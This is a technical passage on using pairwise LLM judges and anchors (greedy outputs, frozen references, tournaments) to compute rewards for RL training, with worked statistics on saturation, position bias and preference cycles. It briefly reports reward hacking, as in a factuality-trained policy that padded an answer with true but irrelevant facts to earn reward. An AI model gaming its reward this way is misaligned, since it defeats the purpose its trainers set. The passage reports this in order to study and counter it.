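| +4 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

The quality gap is 0.4 in every row, but the reward difference is 17 times as large with the anchor at 0 as with the anchor at −4. Both rollouts almost always win against a very weak anchor and almost always lose against a very strong one. The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, an effect called saturation.

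For two rollouts whose scores are g apart and whose midpoint is m above the anchor,

difference = sinh(g/2) / (cosh(m) + cosh(g/2))

Since cosh(m) is smallest at m = 0, the best anchor is halfway between the two rollouts, here at 0.2. An anchor one unit from the midpoint still gives 79% of the largest possible difference, and one two units away gives 42%. Beyond that, each further unit divides the difference by nearly e, or 2.7.

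### When noise hides the difference

A small reward difference is a problem only if the judge measures it imprecisely. Suppose each probability varies between readings with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02 = 0.028. With the anchor at 0, the true difference is 3.5 times as large as this noise, and the worse rollout scores higher about once in 4,000 comparisons. With the anchor at −4, the true difference is only a fifth of the noise, and the worse rollout scores higher 42% of the time, compared with 38% with the anchor at +4.

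Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't help, because it enlarges the noise by the same factor as the signal. In a group of just these two rollouts, with the anchor at −4, 42% of updates would push the policy towards the worse rollout at full strength.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, describe the same failure with judges that score one response at a time. As a policy improves, its rollouts become more alike and their scores move closer together. In one example from training, scores varied about as much when the same rollouts were rescored as they did between different rollouts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates an extreme case for recommendation lists, where the reward is averaged over up to 40 responders. A list that matches an item named by only one responder can earn the same advantage as a list that matches all 40, if the other lists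 match nothing. One training run with this reward diverged, but another that also controlled list length did not, so the paper treats the calculation as a worst case.

Saturation can also be useful. Xu and colleagues use a ground-truth answer as the anchor, so the learning signal fades once a response clearly beats that answer. They value this because it discourages the policy from over-optimising on that prompt. They train with a version of PPO. GRPO's division within each group would largely undo the effect.

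How much a distant anchor lowers the signal-to-noise ratio depends on where the noise comes from. The calculation above assumes equal noise everywhere on the scale. If the reward is a share of N votes, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N), which also shrinks near 0 and 1, though more slowly than the signal. For the difference between the two rollouts to be as large as its own standard deviation, each rollout needs about 50 votes with the anchor at 0, 590 with the anchor at +4 and 860 with the anchor at −4. If the noise is in the log-odds, the sigmoid compresses it together with the signal, so a distant anchor has almost no effect on the ratio. A judge that writes an analysis first is closer to the voting case, because its probability after one analysis is nearly a single vote.

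With one vote per rollout, many groups carry no signal. If four rollouts each have a 98.2% chance of beating the anchor, all four win 93% of the time, which makes every advantage zero. At 50%, all four get the same verdict only 12.5% of the time.

### Twenty-two anchors on one benchmark

Benchmarks that rank language models use anchors, as policy training does, to reduce the number of judge calls. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) notes that comparing n models with each other on m prompts, in both orders, takes m × n × (n − 1) calls. If each model is compared with a single reference model instead, the number of calls grows in proportion to n.

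To measure how much the choice of reference matters, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries and 250 creative-writing requests. Five judges compared the responses of every pair of 22 models on every prompt, rating each comparison as a clear win, a slight win, a tie, a slight loss or a clear loss. Each judge compared each pair only once per prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons, so position bias may have added some noise.

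The researchers then used each model in turn as the anchor. They ranked the models using only the comparisons with that anchor, and checked this ranking against the same judge's ranking from all pairs and against the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows some results with DeepSeek-V3 as judge.

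| Anchor | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Agreement with humans | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, the strongest model | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, a middling model | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, the best match with humans | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Average of all 22 anchors | 0.901 | 0.480 | |

The judge put 79% of model pairs in the same order as people did when the anchor was Qwen3 32B, but only 66% when it was o3. Agreement with the all-pairs ranking is highest when the anchor ranks near the middle and lowest when it ranks at the top or bottom.

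The strongest anchor, o3, gave the lowest agreement on both measures with all five judges. The results for weak anchors are less clear. Llama 4 Maverick was a better-than-average anchor for two judges, perhaps because judges disagreed about which models were weakest. On AlpacaEval, with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the weak Falcon 40B was the worst anchor. Its agreement with the all-pairs ranking was 0.600, compared with 0.964 for the two best anchors, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B.

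Small differences between middling anchors probably mean little. DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking agreed with humans at only 0.495, so the Qwen3 32B anchor apparently did better with less than a tenth as many comparisons. The best of 22 anchors probably scored highest partly by luck.

Saturation explains the pattern. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so wins and losses on those prompts couldn't rank the rest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative for two models if they get different verdicts against the anchor. If both have the same probability p of beating it and there are no ties, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at one half when p = 0.5. Grading the size of each win allows a higher share, but even with the most informative anchor, o3 Mini, only 61% of comparisons were informative. Across anchors, the share of informative comparisons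 accounted for 59% of the variance in agreement with the all-pairs ranking.

Uninformative comparisons increase the number of prompts a benchmark needs. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 of those prompts to detect the difference with 80% probability. This requires 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the anchor and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. A test that also used the size of each win needed about 930 prompts with a typical anchor. If the better model's share is 60% instead of 55%, 251 to 341 prompts in total are enough. Poor anchors are easy to spot, since a trial with ten prompts and a few models reliably ranked the least informative ones near the bottom.

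Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. Agreement with humans differed by 0.181 between the best and worst judges when all pairs were used for the ranking, and by 0.181 to 0.305 between the best and worst anchors for a given judge. But this compares the extremes of 22 anchors with the extremes of only five judges, and a larger set usually has a wider range. The standard deviation is about 0.07 across judges and 0.04 to 0.07 across anchors, so changing the judge typically matters at least as much as changing the anchor.

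### Preferences that form a cycle

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the anchor can shrink the difference between the preference probabilities of two rollouts, x and y, but never reverse it. Their log-odds against the same anchor always differ by s_x − s_y. If a reversal occurs without noise, the preferences don't fit the model.

The clearest case is *non-transitivity*, where a judge prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Even a deterministic judge can do this, for example if it compares condolence notes on three qualities and prefers whichever note is better on two of them.

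| Note | Warmth | Detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| y | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| z | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Note x beats note y on warmth and detail, y beats z on warmth and brevity, and z beats x on detail and brevity. If z is the anchor, y wins and gets a reward of 1, while x loses and gets 0, even though the judge prefers x to y when it compares them directly. Whichever note is the anchor, the other two end up in the opposite order from their direct comparison. More votes wouldn't help, because every verdict is certain.

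### Non-transitivity on AlpacaEval

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for non-transitive preferences among 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers calculated each preference from the probabilities of the verdict tokens and averaged two calls in each response order.

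Their first measure is the share of prompts on which a judge's preferences among three models are non-transitive. They count probabilities from 0.475 to 0.525 as ties, so the measure includes cases such as x beating y, y beating z, and x tying with z. They also report results without the tie band, where almost all the non-transitive cases are true cycles.

| Three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
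|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Worst far behind, other two close | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three models were close, but even then true cycles occurred on fewer than 3% of prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo's high figures come mostly from ties, because it favoured one slot so strongly that averaging the two orders often gave a probability near 0.5.

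The second measure, *soft non-transitivity deviation*, also detects milder departures from the Bradley-Terry model. If x beats y with probability 0.73 and y beats z with probability 0.73, the log-odds add up to 2, so x should beat z with probability 0.88. An observed probability of 0.75 would depart from the model without forming a cycle. The measure predicts each of the three probabilities from the other two and averages the divergence between prediction and observation. For GPT-4-Turbo, it rose from 0.112 when the models were far apart to 0.143 when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 0.26 throughout. The measure doesn't isolate inconsistent estimates of quality, because a constant position bias would raise it above zero even if a judge's estimates were perfectly consistent.

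The true cycles were also strongly linked to order. For the three close models, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdicts in both orders for all three pairs on 217 prompts. Without the tie band, only one of those prompts was non-transitive, compared with 22 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias isn't the only cause, since some non-transitivity remains when verdicts don't depend on order, but in this test it remains on only that one prompt. In Zarei and colleagues' summaries, cycles likewise appeared in at most 1.7% of the groups whose verdicts stayed the same after a swap. Neither result proves that order causes the cycles, because closely matched responses make both flipped verdicts and cycles more likely.

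Averaging both orders instead of picking one at random cut GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's because it turned conflicting verdicts into ties. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned first, its verdicts depended less on order, and the number of consistent prompts rose from 217 to 301. However, its non-transitive cases also rose, from 68 to 153 with the tie band. A likely reason is that reasoning pushes probabilities to 0 or 1, so two conflicting verdicts average almost exactly 0.5 and produce a tie.

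The researchers then used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of models held the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of models. A move of one place counts as a change in both figures, so the rankings look less stable than they would under Kendall's tau. The averaged win rates contained no true cycle, but when the researchers drew a single order at random for each comparison, one appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

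The proposed remedy is a round-robin tournament, with a Bradley-Terry fit to turn the results into scores. This raised agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.632 to 0.684 on Kendall's tau. Correcting for response length helped much more, raising agreement to 0.821 with a single baseline and 0.863 with the tournament. A version with fewer comparisons matches each new model against a few opponents, mostly those closest to it in estimated strength. Adding a twentieth model then takes five opponents instead of 19, and the rankings were almost as good. A tournament spreads the effect of cycles over many opponents but doesn't remove the cycles, so *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) tries to reduce them before fitting any scores.

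### From ranking models to ranking rollouts

Saturation follows from the shape of the sigmoid, so it affects rollouts as well as models. But its size depends on the distance to the anchor, and rollouts of one policy probably differ less than 22 models from several developers do. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also stress that the anchor should be close in ability to whatever it helps to compare, so what counts as "mediocre" rises with the strength of the models. For a policy, this favours an anchor near the level of its rollouts, such as its greedy output, over a fixed text that the policy may outgrow. *Writing-RL* (2025) encountered this problem with weak references.

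The benchmark results may understate the damage a poor anchor does to rewards. Even with o3 as the anchor, the ranking agreed with the all-pairs ranking at 0.818, because each model's score pooled 750 comparisons, but a rollout usually gets only one or two. The sample sizes above don't apply to rewards either, because they are for comparing two models across many prompts, while GRPO compares several rollouts on a single prompt.

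Some of the instability on AlpacaEval may not apply to rollouts. Averaging over prompts can make a ranking depend on the baseline even if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model on every prompt. Suppose model x scores 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half, while model y always scores 0. Model x wins 25% of comparisons and y wins 5% against a baseline that always scores 3, but x wins 75% and y wins 95% against one that always scores −3. The ranking reverses even though the judge's preferences contain no cycle. GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt, so this kind of reversal can't affect the order of their rewards.

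Cycles do occur among responses from a single model. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled several responses to each of 100 prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had Qwen3-14B compare them using a checklist for each prompt. They averaged over both orders and five calls but still often found cycles once the number of responses was large enough. In some cases, no response beat all the others. Judging each checklist item separately made cycles less common but didn't eliminate them, which suggests that combining several criteria into one verdict causes some of the cycles, as it does for the three notes. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) instead attributes cycles to random fluctuations in the judge. Averaging repeated calls would remove these cycles but not those caused by conflicting criteria.

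The number of cycles grows quickly with group size, because four rollouts contain four sets of three and sixteen contain 560. At the 2.9% rate that GPT-4-Turbo showed for close models, four rollouts would average about 0.1 cycles and sixteen would average about 16. With a single anchor, the judge never compares two rollouts directly, so the software would still produce an orderly ranking, and the cycles would not be visible in it.

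## The policy's own greedy output as the anchor

A good anchor is close in quality to the rollouts, and the policy can write one itself. The software decodes the policy greedily once per prompt, shows the judge each rollout in slot A and the greedy output in slot B, and uses the judge's probability of answering "A" as the reward. For a prompt x, a rollout y and the greedy output g,

reward(y) = P("A" | x, y in slot A, g in slot B)

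This is the formula in *RRC*, although Wang and colleagues assigned the slots at random in their experiments. With random assignment, the reward is the probability of the letter assigned to the rollout. Because g comes from the current policy, the software can't prepare it before training.

The recipe goes back to a 2023 algorithm in which the judge never saw the greedy output next to a rollout.

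### ReMax: subtracting the greedy output's reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed *ReMax* to remove the value model from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The value model predicts reward and takes up about half of the training memory. The researchers started from REINFORCE, an older algorithm that multiplies the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by that rollout's reward. Its updates are correct on average, but they vary so much that REINFORCE failed to improve a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

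ReMax reduces this variation with a baseline. An ordinary reward model scores the rollout and the greedy output separately, and the software uses the difference:

update = [r(y) − r(g)] × ∇ log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy produces y.

Suppose a policy can write only two notes, a warm one with probability 0.4 and a plain one with probability 0.6. The reward model scores the warm note 5 and the plain one 3. Greedy decoding produces the plain note, so the baseline is 3. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of writing the warm note, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.6 for the warm note and −0.4 for the plain one.

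| | Update after the warm note | Update after the plain note | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | −0.4 × 3 = −1.2 | 0.48 | 4.23 |
| Reward minus baseline | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | −0.4 × 0 = 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The average update is the same, but its variance is 12 times smaller. The average never changes, because a baseline b contributes

Σ_y π(y) × b × ∇ log π(y) = b × ∇ Σ_y π(y) = b × ∇ 1 = 0

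The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) gives the general condition that the baseline must be independent of the sampled response y once the prompt is fixed. The greedy output g meets this condition because the software generates it without using y.

It is less certain that subtracting the baseline lowers the variance. Li and colleagues prove that it does for a policy that chooses between two one-token responses, as long as the better one has a probability of at most 0.5, and conjecture that the result holds more widely. Even in the simple case, the rewards must be positive. If the two notes had rewards of +1 and −1, subtracting the baseline would raise the variance from 0.01 to 0.35.

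In experiments with Llama-2-7B, ReMax reached the same average reward as PPO, and one pass over the data took 2.8 hours instead of 6.0. The extra greedy response raised generation time from 5.1 to 10.6 seconds per iteration, but removing the value model cut the time for computing gradients from 52.9 to 25.8 seconds. GRPO has no value model to remove, so an extra greedy response would add generation time without saving time elsewhere. Subtracting its reward would also have no effect, because GRPO already subtracts the group mean.

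### GRAM: showing the greedy output to the judge

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, put the greedy output inside the judge's prompt. During policy training, their judge compares each rollout with the greedy output in both orders:

reward(y) = [P("A" | y in slot A, g in slot B) + P("B" | g in slot A, y in slot B)] / 2

The formula in *RRC*, by several of the same researchers, keeps only the first term. This halves the number of judge calls but leaves the position bias in the reward.

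The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO and tested it on AlpacaEval, correcting for response length. Its win rate was 3.1% before this training. It rose to 11.1% with GRAM as the judge, 5.8% with a generative judge that lacked GRAM's special pre-training, and 4.1% with a reward model that scores one response at a time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding a response for being better than a reference works better than rewarding its quality directly, and cite *ReMax* as support. Their experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The two generative judges gave very different results even though both used a reference, and the single-response model differed from them in design and training, not just in lacking a reference. *ReMax* is also weak support, because its reward model scores each response alone.

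### How the anchor changes the objective

ReMax maximises the policy's average score, whatever the greedy output is worth. With the greedy output in the judge's prompt, the policy maximises its average chance of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, and without position bias, that is the average of

sigmoid(s_y − s_g)

where s_y and s_g are the scores of the rollout and the greedy output. These objectives can favour different policies. Suppose a policy could learn to write plain notes, which always score 1, or ambitious notes, which score 4 half the time and −1.5 the other half. Ambitious notes have the higher average score, 1.25. The next table shows the average reward for each style.

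| Greedy output's score | Plain notes | Ambitious notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The reliable style wins more often against a weak anchor, but only the ambitious style has much chance against a strong one. Subtracting the greedy output's score instead would leave ambitious notes ahead by 0.25 in every row.

The sigmoid causes this difference. Converting the judge's probability back to log-odds would give s_y − s_g, the quantity ReMax uses, and GRPO would then cancel s_g. Using log-odds as the reward would therefore make the anchor irrelevant for a judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. For real judges, the anchor can matter even with log-odds. If the greedy note is cold, for instance, the judge may compare the notes mainly on warmth, while a rambling greedy note could lead it to compare them mainly on length.

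### A standard that moves

The policy's greedy output changes as the policy changes. In an appendix to *RRC*, Wang and colleagues argue that drawing anchors from the current policy makes training less stable. With such anchors, a change in the policy's parameters affects the average reward through both the rollouts and the anchors. The full gradient therefore has a term for each, but ordinary training computes only the rollout term because it treats the anchor as fixed text.

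The second term can be as large as the first. Suppose the anchor is a random sample from the policy, just like the rollouts, and the judge has no position bias. Rollouts and anchors are then interchangeable, so the average reward is 0.5 for every policy. The full gradient is therefore zero, so the two terms cancel. The policy can learn only because the software omits the second term and trains the policy to beat its current outputs.

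The argument fits greedy anchors less well. A small change in the parameters usually doesn't change the most probable token at any step, so the greedy text stays the same. When one of those tokens changes, the rest of the text can change with it. The standard therefore changes abruptly, and at different times for different prompts.

How much this matters depends on the algorithm. GRPO calculates a new mean for every group, so it adjusts when a stronger anchor lowers all the rewards. PPO's value model has to predict rewards that fall as the anchor improves, even for responses of unchanged quality. The appendix contains a derivation but no measurements. *RRC*'s experiments produced better policies with frozen anchors, but they also changed the software's reward calculation.

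A reference that changes with the policy also hides progress. If the rollouts and the greedy output improve or worsen by the same amount, the average reward stays the same, so developers need a separate test. *RRC* saved the policy every 100 steps and compared its answers with GPT-4o's on 500 validation prompts. *GRAM* kept the version with the best reward on validation prompts, which works only if every version is compared with the same reference.

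### Close contests and shared mistakes

The practical case for the greedy anchor is strong because the anchor needs no reference answers and adds only one generated response per prompt, an increase of one eighth for a group of eight.

In theory, the comparison also stays close, because the greedy output improves with the policy. This holds only if sampled responses are about as good as the greedy output. At a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, they may be much worse.

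Position bias also has the most influence on close contests. If a judge adds 1 to the log-odds of slot A, a rollout as good as the greedy output scores 0.73 in slot A and 0.27 in slot B. When slots are assigned at random, the assignment can therefore easily outweigh a real difference between two rollouts that are about as good as the anchor.

Always putting the rollouts in slot A removes this randomness. But if the judge adds 2 to slot A's log-odds, a greedy output with the same score as the rollouts acts like an anchor 2 points below them, which undoes much of the benefit of a close anchor.

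Lin Shi and colleagues measured the link between closeness and position bias only on fixed pairs, so the size of the effect is unknown when a judge compares rollouts with greedy outputs from a policy in training.

Another objection is that the judge may miss mistakes that the policy makes often. Suppose a user asks what dose of a medicine is safe, and the greedy output and most rollouts give the same wrong dose. When the judge compares two answers with the same error, nothing in either answer contradicts it, and the verdict may depend on style. A rollout with the correct dose does contradict the greedy output, but a judge that doesn't know the right dose could pick either one. A correct reference answer would expose the error in every comparison. The argument is plausible, but none of the experiments described here measures how often judges miss errors for this reason.

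Greedy decoding can also get stuck in a loop, where each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more likely. Almost any rollout would beat a looping anchor, so the rewards for that prompt would saturate. Looping is probably more common with small or lightly trained models.

### Rubric-ARM: three possible rewards

For Rubric-ARM, the judge that writes a list of criteria before comparing responses, Xu and colleagues describe their use of the greedy output as "ReMax-style". But like GRAM, they show it to the judge and don't subtract its score. Rubric-ARM writes one list of criteria for the prompt and uses it to compare each rollout with the greedy output in both orders. The judge returns only a winner each time, and the reward is the average of the two results:

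| Verdicts | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rollout wins in both orders | 1 |
| Each response wins once | 0.5 |
| Greedy output wins in both orders | 0 |

As with any rule that counts disagreements as ties, many rollouts can get the same reward. Suppose that in a group of eight, two rollouts win twice, five get split verdicts and one loses twice. The mean reward is 0.5625, and the advantages are +1.46 for the two winners, −0.21 for the five in the middle and −1.88 for the loser. The five get identical advantages even if one is clearly better than another. If all eight get split verdicts, the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Close contests are the greedy anchor's main strength, but they also make split verdicts, and therefore tied rewards, more likely.

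Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two different judges. IFEval and IFBench test whether a response follows precise instructions. The average weights IFEval, IFBench and AlpacaEval equally.

| Policy | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 28.2 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 46.8 |
| Trained with RM-R1 | 78.4 | 30.6 | 53.2 | 42.7 | 52.3 |
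| Trained with Rubric-ARM | 81.0 | 34.8 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 55.4 |

Training with Rubric-ARM raised the average by 8.6 points, 3.1 more than training with RM-R1. Much of the gain came from AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose by 22.7 points. Correcting for length reduced that increase to 8.6 points, so longer responses probably account for much of the improvement.

These results compare judges, so they don't show whether the greedy output is a good anchor. Another experiment in the same study comes closer to testing that. It used Rubric-ARM with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The judge compared two rollouts directly, without a greedy output, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the same rollout won in both orders. After several rounds, the policy scored 80.8 on IFEval, 35.4 on IFBench, and 52.0 and 44.0 on AlpacaEval.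 Averaged in the same way, these scores come to 54.7, compared with 55.4 for GRPO with the greedy anchor. The training algorithms also differ, but these results are not evidence that comparing rollouts with the greedy output is much better than comparing them with each other.

### ArenaRL: greedy anchors and tournaments

*ArenaRL* provides a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to plan trips with online tools, using five ways of ranking a group of eight plans. The judge read the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer. It scored both plans in a pair, once in each order, and the software added each plan's two scores.

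In the anchor scheme, the group had one greedy plan and seven sampled plans, and the judge compared each sampled plan with the greedy one. The software then ranked all eight by score, averaging the greedy plan's score over its seven comparisons. The best plan received a reward of 1 and the worst 0, with the others evenly spaced between them. Unlike the probability formula, this reward depends only on rank. The greedy plan also received an advantage, although policy-gradient methods assume that the policy sampled every response it learns from.

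The "seeded" tournament started with the same seven comparisons and used the resulting ranking to arrange a knockout, in which the highest-ranked plan met the lowest-ranked one first. This kept strong plans from eliminating each other early. Plans that survived longer ranked higher, and average scores broke ties between plans that lost in the same round.

The test used 250 travel requests, 50 of each of five types. The table shows how often two judge models preferred the trained policy's plan to a reference plan by a strong commercial model, excluding ties.

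| Ranking scheme | Pairs compared per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Greedy anchor alone | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (plans with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random start | 14 | 30.2% |
| Greedy anchor, then knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The greedy anchor alone achieved about 70% of the improvement from comparing all pairs, with a quarter of the comparisons. The seeded knockout achieved nearly all of it with half the comparisons. Some of its advantage over the anchor alone may come from using twice as many comparisons. But double elimination used as many comparisons as the seeded knockout and scored 2.3 points lower, which suggests that the greedy ranking helped, though the two tournaments also had different rules.

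Zhang and colleagues attribute the anchor scheme's weaker result to a loss of resolution. Comparing each of two plans with the greedy output may miss a small difference between them. Exact Bradley-Terry probabilities would preserve that difference, but real verdicts are coarse and noisy.

Suppose two rollouts have scores of 0.2 and −0.2, and the anchor has a score of 0. If the judge compares the rollouts directly and samples one verdict, it picks the better one 60% of the time. If it compares each with the anchor, the better rollout wins its comparison 55% of the time and the worse one 45%. The possible outcomes are:

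| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the better rollout beats the anchor | 30% |
| Only the worse rollout beats the anchor | 20% |
| Both win or both lose | 50% |

The anchor method uses two verdicts instead of one and leaves the rollouts tied half the time. If those ties are broken at random, the better rollout comes first only 55% of the time overall. This is the best case, because the anchor is exactly halfway between the rollouts. Scores with many possible values, as in *ArenaRL*, reduce ties but not noise. Comparing two plans directly may also help a judge detect a difference, such as a missed train connection, that it would overlook when comparing each with a third plan.

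The results for each type of request make the evidence for this explanation less clear.

| Type of request | Greedy anchor alone | Greedy anchor, then knockout | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding nearby places | 41.3% | 69.9% | 66.3% |
| Average of the other four types | 24.4% | 23.2% | 24.5% |

The schemes that use more compute outperformed the greedy anchor only on requests to find nearby places. On the other four types, the greedy anchor alone did as well as comparing all pairs. If using a single anchor generally made it harder to distinguish between plans, performance should have dropped more evenly across types, unless plans for the other four differed so clearly that comparing them with the anchor was enough to separate them. With 50 requests per type, the gap of 25 to 29 points on nearby places is too large to be sampling error in the test alone, but it could partly reflect chance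 differences between training runs.

GRPO with a judge that scored each answer separately reached 16.4%, the same as before reinforcement learning. Even the greedy anchor alone did much better. But the single-answer judge was given only the final answers, without the reasoning or tool calls, so the difference doesn't come from pairwise comparison alone.

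## Other anchors and comparisons without an anchor

Besides the greedy output, a judge can compare a rollout with text that a model wrote before training began, another rollout from the same group, or many other texts in turn. The choice determines how many judge calls a group needs and whether the standard of comparison rises as the policy improves.

### The best of several early responses

In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu and colleagues compare each rollout with what they call a ground-truth answer, although nobody has checked that it is correct. Before training, the initial policy writes n responses to each prompt. A reward model scores them one at a time, and the highest-scoring response is the anchor for that prompt throughout training. The judge compares each rollout with the anchor in both orders, so eight rollouts need 16 judge calls. The reward is the average of the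 judge's two probabilities that the rollout is better.

Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter policy this way, using PPO. It scored 52.3 overall on their internal tests, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO, and averaged 72.3 across eight public benchmarks, compared with 71.2. It scored 4.0 points higher than ordinary PPO on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, and 1.5 points lower on coding.

They attribute much of the gain to less reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the judge instead of improving. Part of their argument is that the reward saturates, so the signal fades once a rollout clearly beats the anchor. They also derive an upper limit on how far one update can move the policy's probabilities. The limit is proportional to the average squared advantage, so saturated rewards lower it.

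However, a lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller step. Saturation also weakens the signal on prompts where every rollout loses badly, which may be where the policy has the most to learn. The experiment doesn't test the claim directly, because no run kept the pairwise judge and removed only the saturation. The two runs used different kinds of reward model, and the pairwise one was more accurate on two of three test sets.

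The anchor also caused a problem for PPO's value model, because the reward depends on a text that the policy isn't given. Xu and colleagues tried training the value model with and without the anchor as input. For the version without it, they first trained a single-response model to imitate the pairwise judge, then used that model's scores as the value model's targets. Including the anchor gave results that were 2.3 to 3.1 points better on five of six skills and 0.4 points worse on instruction following.

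The researchers seem to have overstated the risk that a value model that sees the anchor would misdirect the policy. The software chose the anchor without using the rollout, so a prediction that depends on the anchor is still a valid baseline, at least if the prediction is accurate. GRPO has no value model, so it avoids this issue. The imitation step had a clearer problem. Its formula requires the difference between two responses' scores to equal the probability that one beats the other. For two identical responses, the difference is 0 and the probability is 0.5, so no scores can satisfy the formula.

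Another of their experiments changed only the anchor's quality. They trained a smaller policy against anchors that came from the same starting model but were selected in different ways. The scores are averages over six skills.

| Anchor | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 responses | 40.1 |
| One random response | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
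| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better anchors produced better policies up to the best of 30, after which the policies got worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model used to select the anchor causes this decline, because the highest of 50 scores is more likely to be a scoring error.

As an anchor, the random response did worse than the worst of five, which the paper attributes to the random response's uneven quality across prompts. If quality is normally distributed, the worst of five does vary less, with a standard deviation about two-thirds that of a single draw. But the whole table spans only 2.5 points, and without repeated runs it is hard to know how much of that is chance.

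### The untrained model as a guardrail

A frozen anchor can also stop a policy from getting worse at one thing while it learns another. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to make fewer false statements in long answers. Their main reward was roughly the share of an answer's factual claims that a web search supported.

A policy can earn this reward with true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing facts about immigration law. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 0.1 for beating the original model. For each comparison, the original model answers the question and then judges which answer is better. It does both in one call per rollout, but the rollouts in a group may be compared with slightly different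 anchors.

| Reward | Claims supported | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | – |
| Supported claims only | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Supported claims and amount of detail | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Supported claims and bonus for beating the original | 68.1% | 54.4% |

The bonus raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered factual precision by 1.6 points. GPT-4o judged the win rates, so the improvement isn't just an effect of testing with the training judge.

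This anchor works better as a guardrail than as the main reward. Once every rollout for a prompt beats the original model, they all get the same bonus, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The bonus affects the advantages again only if some rollouts start losing. If the bonus were the whole reward, training on that prompt would stop once every rollout won.

### Eight frozen responses

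*RRC* uses eight frozen anchors per prompt, so that a reward doesn't depend on a single opponent. A reference policy generates the anchors before training. The judge compares each rollout with all eight, and the reward is proportional to the number of anchors the rollout beats.

Using several anchors of different quality can reduce saturation. If two rollouts have scores of 3 and 3.4, their chances of winning against one anchor with a score of 0 differ by 0.015. Against three anchors with scores of −3, 0 and 3, their chances differ by 0.038 on average, mostly because of the anchor at 3. The benefit depends on how varied the anchors are, and responses from one model to one prompt may be similar.

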